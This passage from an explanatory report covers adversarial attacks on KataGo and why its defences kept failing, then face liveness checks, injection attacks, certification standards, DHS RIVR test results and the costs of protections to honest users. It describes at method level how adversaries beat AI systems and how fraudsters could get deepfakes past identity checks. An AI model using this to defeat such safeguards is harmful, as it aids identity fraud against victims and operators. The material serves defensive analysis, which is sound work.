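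The researchers then blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones without detecting that the whole ring was about to be captured. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits. An unpatched KataGo lost 72% of the time even with ten million visits. Yet amateur players can beat both adversaries, which are good only at exploiting KataGo.

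KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the improved versions and tested two more defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional networks. They could beat every version:

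| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Further positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

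The defences helped. The developer's training stopped the original ring attack completely. *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The long ring attack, which had beaten the nine-round version 81% of the time, won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

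Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one known attack takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. They suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually work, but the long-ring adversary took less than 5% as much computing to train as the network it beat.

Go should be an easy case for a defender. The attacker can only make legal moves, the program is far better than its opponents, and playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attacks. Someone trying to fool a door camera has many more options, because they can dress, light and move a face in many ways. But the researchers practised on a copy of KataGo that did not change. An operator who limits queries and updates the network often would give an attacker less chance to practise like this.

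### Checking the face and checking the camera

A passive liveness check judges an ordinary selfie, while an active one asks the user to do something, such as turn their head. Injection detection instead examines how the video reached the software. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, lists possible signs of injection in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* They include a virtual camera, an emulator (software that imitates a phone) and a location that does not fit the identity document. A phone app can usually check for these signs better than a web page can.

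Some checks cover both. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) describes one that Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher, presented at a conference. The phone displays random shapes, and the software checks that their reflections appear in the right order in the user's eyes. A video recorded in advance would show the wrong reflections, even if it was a genuine recording of the victim. To pass, a fraudster would need software that adds the right reflections in real time.

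A service can also rely less on the camera. In Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood*, Victor Mendez of the company Verifyo argues that services should, where possible, accept identity data that carries the issuer's cryptographic signature. No picture of a face can forge such a signature. The service must still check that the person using the data is its rightful owner, and the method doesn't work with documents such as US state identity cards, which lack the chips and signatures of electronic passports.

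### What a certificate covers

Buyers of these products often look for a certificate. The three main standards cover different attacks:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testing whether a system detects prints, screens, masks and similar objects in front of a camera | Injection |
| CEN/TS 18099, published in late 2024 | Testing whether a system detects injected data | Presentation attacks |
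| Face verification certification of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association | Laboratory tests of the system, including false accepts and false rejects, and requirements about injection | A compulsory independent laboratory test with injection attacks |

Passing a test for presentation attacks provides no evidence that a system can detect injection attacks, or vice versa. A liveness check that recognises prints by their paper texture and screens by their glare could pass a presentation test perfectly and still miss an injected video. An injection detector may correctly establish that a video came from the phone's own camera while the person in front of it wears a silicone mask.

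Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reports that a security firm spent 16 days trying to get injected video past Innovatrics' software and failed. A different laboratory tested the software with prints, screens and masks. Both results apply only to the attacks the testers tried.

The ISO standard does not set a pass mark, according to *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* by Paravision, which sells face recognition. Paravision says the test laboratory iBeta chose its own attack levels and thresholds, which have become the usual benchmark. FIDO does set limits for false accepts and false rejects, and recently tightened them to match NIST's identity guidelines more closely.

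### The US government's tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial identity checks with real volunteers in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* gives the main results of the first round:

| Check | Honest users who passed, median product | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a document | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
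| Liveness | 96% | 53% for the most successful attack, median product |
| Document | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents, median product |

About one in four honest users failed somewhere in the process, as expected if the failures were independent, since the share passing every step would then be $0.99 \times 0.96 \times 0.79 \approx 0.75$.

A fraudster who can choose whose identity to steal makes face matching less secure than its excellent result suggests. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median product made about 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim. Someone with several stolen cards can pick one belonging to a person of his own age, sex and background.

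Documents caused the most trouble for honest users. Biometric Update's *Inside DHS's RIVR* reports that some of the fraudulent cards cost only $50 to $100, and that Arun Vemury, the department's biometrics adviser, had difficulty telling them from genuine ones. DHS photographed the cards under controlled conditions, so products may do worse with photos customers take at home.

The median liveness product missed nearly half of the most successful attacks, but some products did much better overall. Of the 12 passive products in the 2025 test, only one met the department's limit for missed attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for it and for two active products, one of which comes from Identy.io:

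| Product | Type | Attacks missed | Honest users rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% | Not given |

These three are among the best. DHS does not name the products it tests, so the public learns who made a product only if the company discloses it, and companies with poor results have little reason to do so.

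*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 DHS announced a second round with tougher pictures and an experimental test of deepfake detectors. DHS will ask each company that enters a detector for 1,000 deepfake images that its own product detects but others might miss. This is a clever way to collect varied fakes, but none of them will fool every product. DHS has also asked other organisations for fakes, which may include some that do.

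Applications for the deepfake test should open in December, and testing will continue into 2027, so there are no results yet. The published plans cover whether a detector recognises fake images from different generators, but they don't describe a separate test of whether a product notices that someone has bypassed the camera. Detectors may also do better in the test than in everyday use. NIST's *GenAI* page on its own 2026 evaluation reports that detectors' performance drops by 45–50% between academic tests and deployment.

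### When two checks miss the same fake

It is tempting to multiply the error rates of two checks. If each misses 10% of fakes, together they seem to miss only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. This is true only if their failures are independent. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

A fake that gets past the first check is probably a good one, so the second is more likely to miss it too. If each check alone misses 10% of fakes and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, the two together miss $0.01 + 0.09\rho$ of the fakes. That is 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. When it is 1, they miss 10%, so the second check adds nothing.

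Even a correct average miss rate can mislead. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 different fakes get past both checks, the number expected if the checks fail independently. A fraudster who finds one of those 10 will keep using it, so the combined miss rate for the fakes he submits will be 100% rather than 1%. In the Pepper's Ghost attack, for example, Fitzsimmons and Czajka aimed a single blended image at both the face match and the liveness check.

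Two checks are more useful together if they fail for different reasons. A second liveness network trained on similar pictures may share many of the first one's weaknesses. A better deepfake would not fool a check of the phone's camera software, because that check does not examine the picture. Combining similar checks can still help, though. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several passive liveness products improved results in a NIST test of 82 such products, so their failures did not overlap completely.

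### Limits on what an attacker can do

A limit on attempts makes it harder to find a fake that works. If 1% of fakes get past both checks, a fraudster who tries different ones has about a 5% chance of success after five attempts and a 63% chance after 100. But the operator has to recognise that the attempts come from the same person. The man arrested in Murcia allegedly made 38 attempts under more than 30 names, so a limit of five per name would hardly have affected him. A limit per device or payment method might have, until he changed those too.

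An operator can also limit what a new account may do, which works even if the operator never recognises the fake. In the invented company's case, an attempt cost the fraudster $150, succeeded 40% of the time and brought in $5,000 when it did. If a new account can move only $300, an attempt brings in $120 on average, so he loses $30. He breaks even at a limit of $150 / 0.4 = $375.

A patient fraudster can wait until the limit ends, so Haider recommends another check before the first large withdrawal or transfer. By then, the bank has also had time to notice odd behaviour or hear from the victim.

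### Can people spot the fakes?

People are bad at recognising fakes by eye. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 people judged whether photographs of faces were real or computer-generated. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group, given training and feedback, was right 59% of the time. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on different kinds of deepfakes and found an average accuracy of about 56% overall and about 57% for videos.

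Many participants in such studies were ordinary volunteers, and trained bank staff might do better. But the fakes have improved since then. Suppose a bank's reviewers judge both real and fake videos correctly 57% of the time, and 50 of the 1,000 videos they review are fake. They would catch about 28 of the fakes and wrongly reject about 408 honest applicants.

Human review works better if staff have more than the video to go on. Haider recommends giving them a short script for checking warnings about the device, comparing the applicant's details and deciding whether to ask for a second step. That step could be a new selfie on another device, a branch visit or a call to a phone number the bank has verified some other way, which lets staff check with the real customer without having to be good at spotting deepfakes.

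Live calls also give staff a chance to notice glitches, like the lag in Murcia, but better software would lag less.

### What honest users pay

Even a good liveness check can become a nuisance outside a well-lit room. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive products on selfies from 634 volunteers, who used three models of phone. The makers had set their products to reject 1% of real people. The researchers counted how many products stayed below 3% on all three phones:

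| Conditions | Average share of real people rejected | Products below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff help | 4% | 7 of 9 |
| Office lighting, automatic capture | 8% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff help | 14% | 1 of 9 |

Low light raised the odds of a false reject about fourfold. Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical product's false-reject rate would rise from 1.4% to 5.4%. The product that passed all three tests rejected at most 2% of people on any phone. But a product that accepted everyone would have done even better, because the experiment included no attacks.

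The protections place quite different burdens on honest users:

| Protection | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | More errors on ordinary pictures, about six percentage points in the RobustBench example |
| Randomised smoothing | More errors because of the noise, and possibly a delay |
| Refusing unfamiliar inputs | A share that the operator chooses, such as 1%, has to try something else |
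| Passive liveness check | A few seconds; in office light, from almost no false rejects to 44% on the worst product and phone |
| Active liveness check | About 23 seconds and 5% false rejects for one of the better products |
| Document check | About one in five fails with the median product |
| Injection and device checks | Problems for people with old or unusual phones; no good figures |
| Limit on attempts | Lockouts for people whose genuine attempts keep failing |
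| Limit on new accounts | Every new customer has to wait or pass another check before moving large sums |
| Human review | A wait for everyone under review, and a rejection for some |

A limit on new accounts may be the fairest of these protections, because it inconveniences everyone slightly without shutting anyone out. It does not help where a single false accept does all the damage, as with a door lock or an age check.

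How often a liveness check rejects customers can depend on factors they don't realize matter, such as lighting and phone model. In low light, one product rejected 66% of the people who used an iPhone 14 and 4% of those who used a Samsung Galaxy S22. In office light, it rejected almost nobody on either phone. A bank that uses this product could ask a rejected customer to turn on a lamp before telling her to visit a branch.
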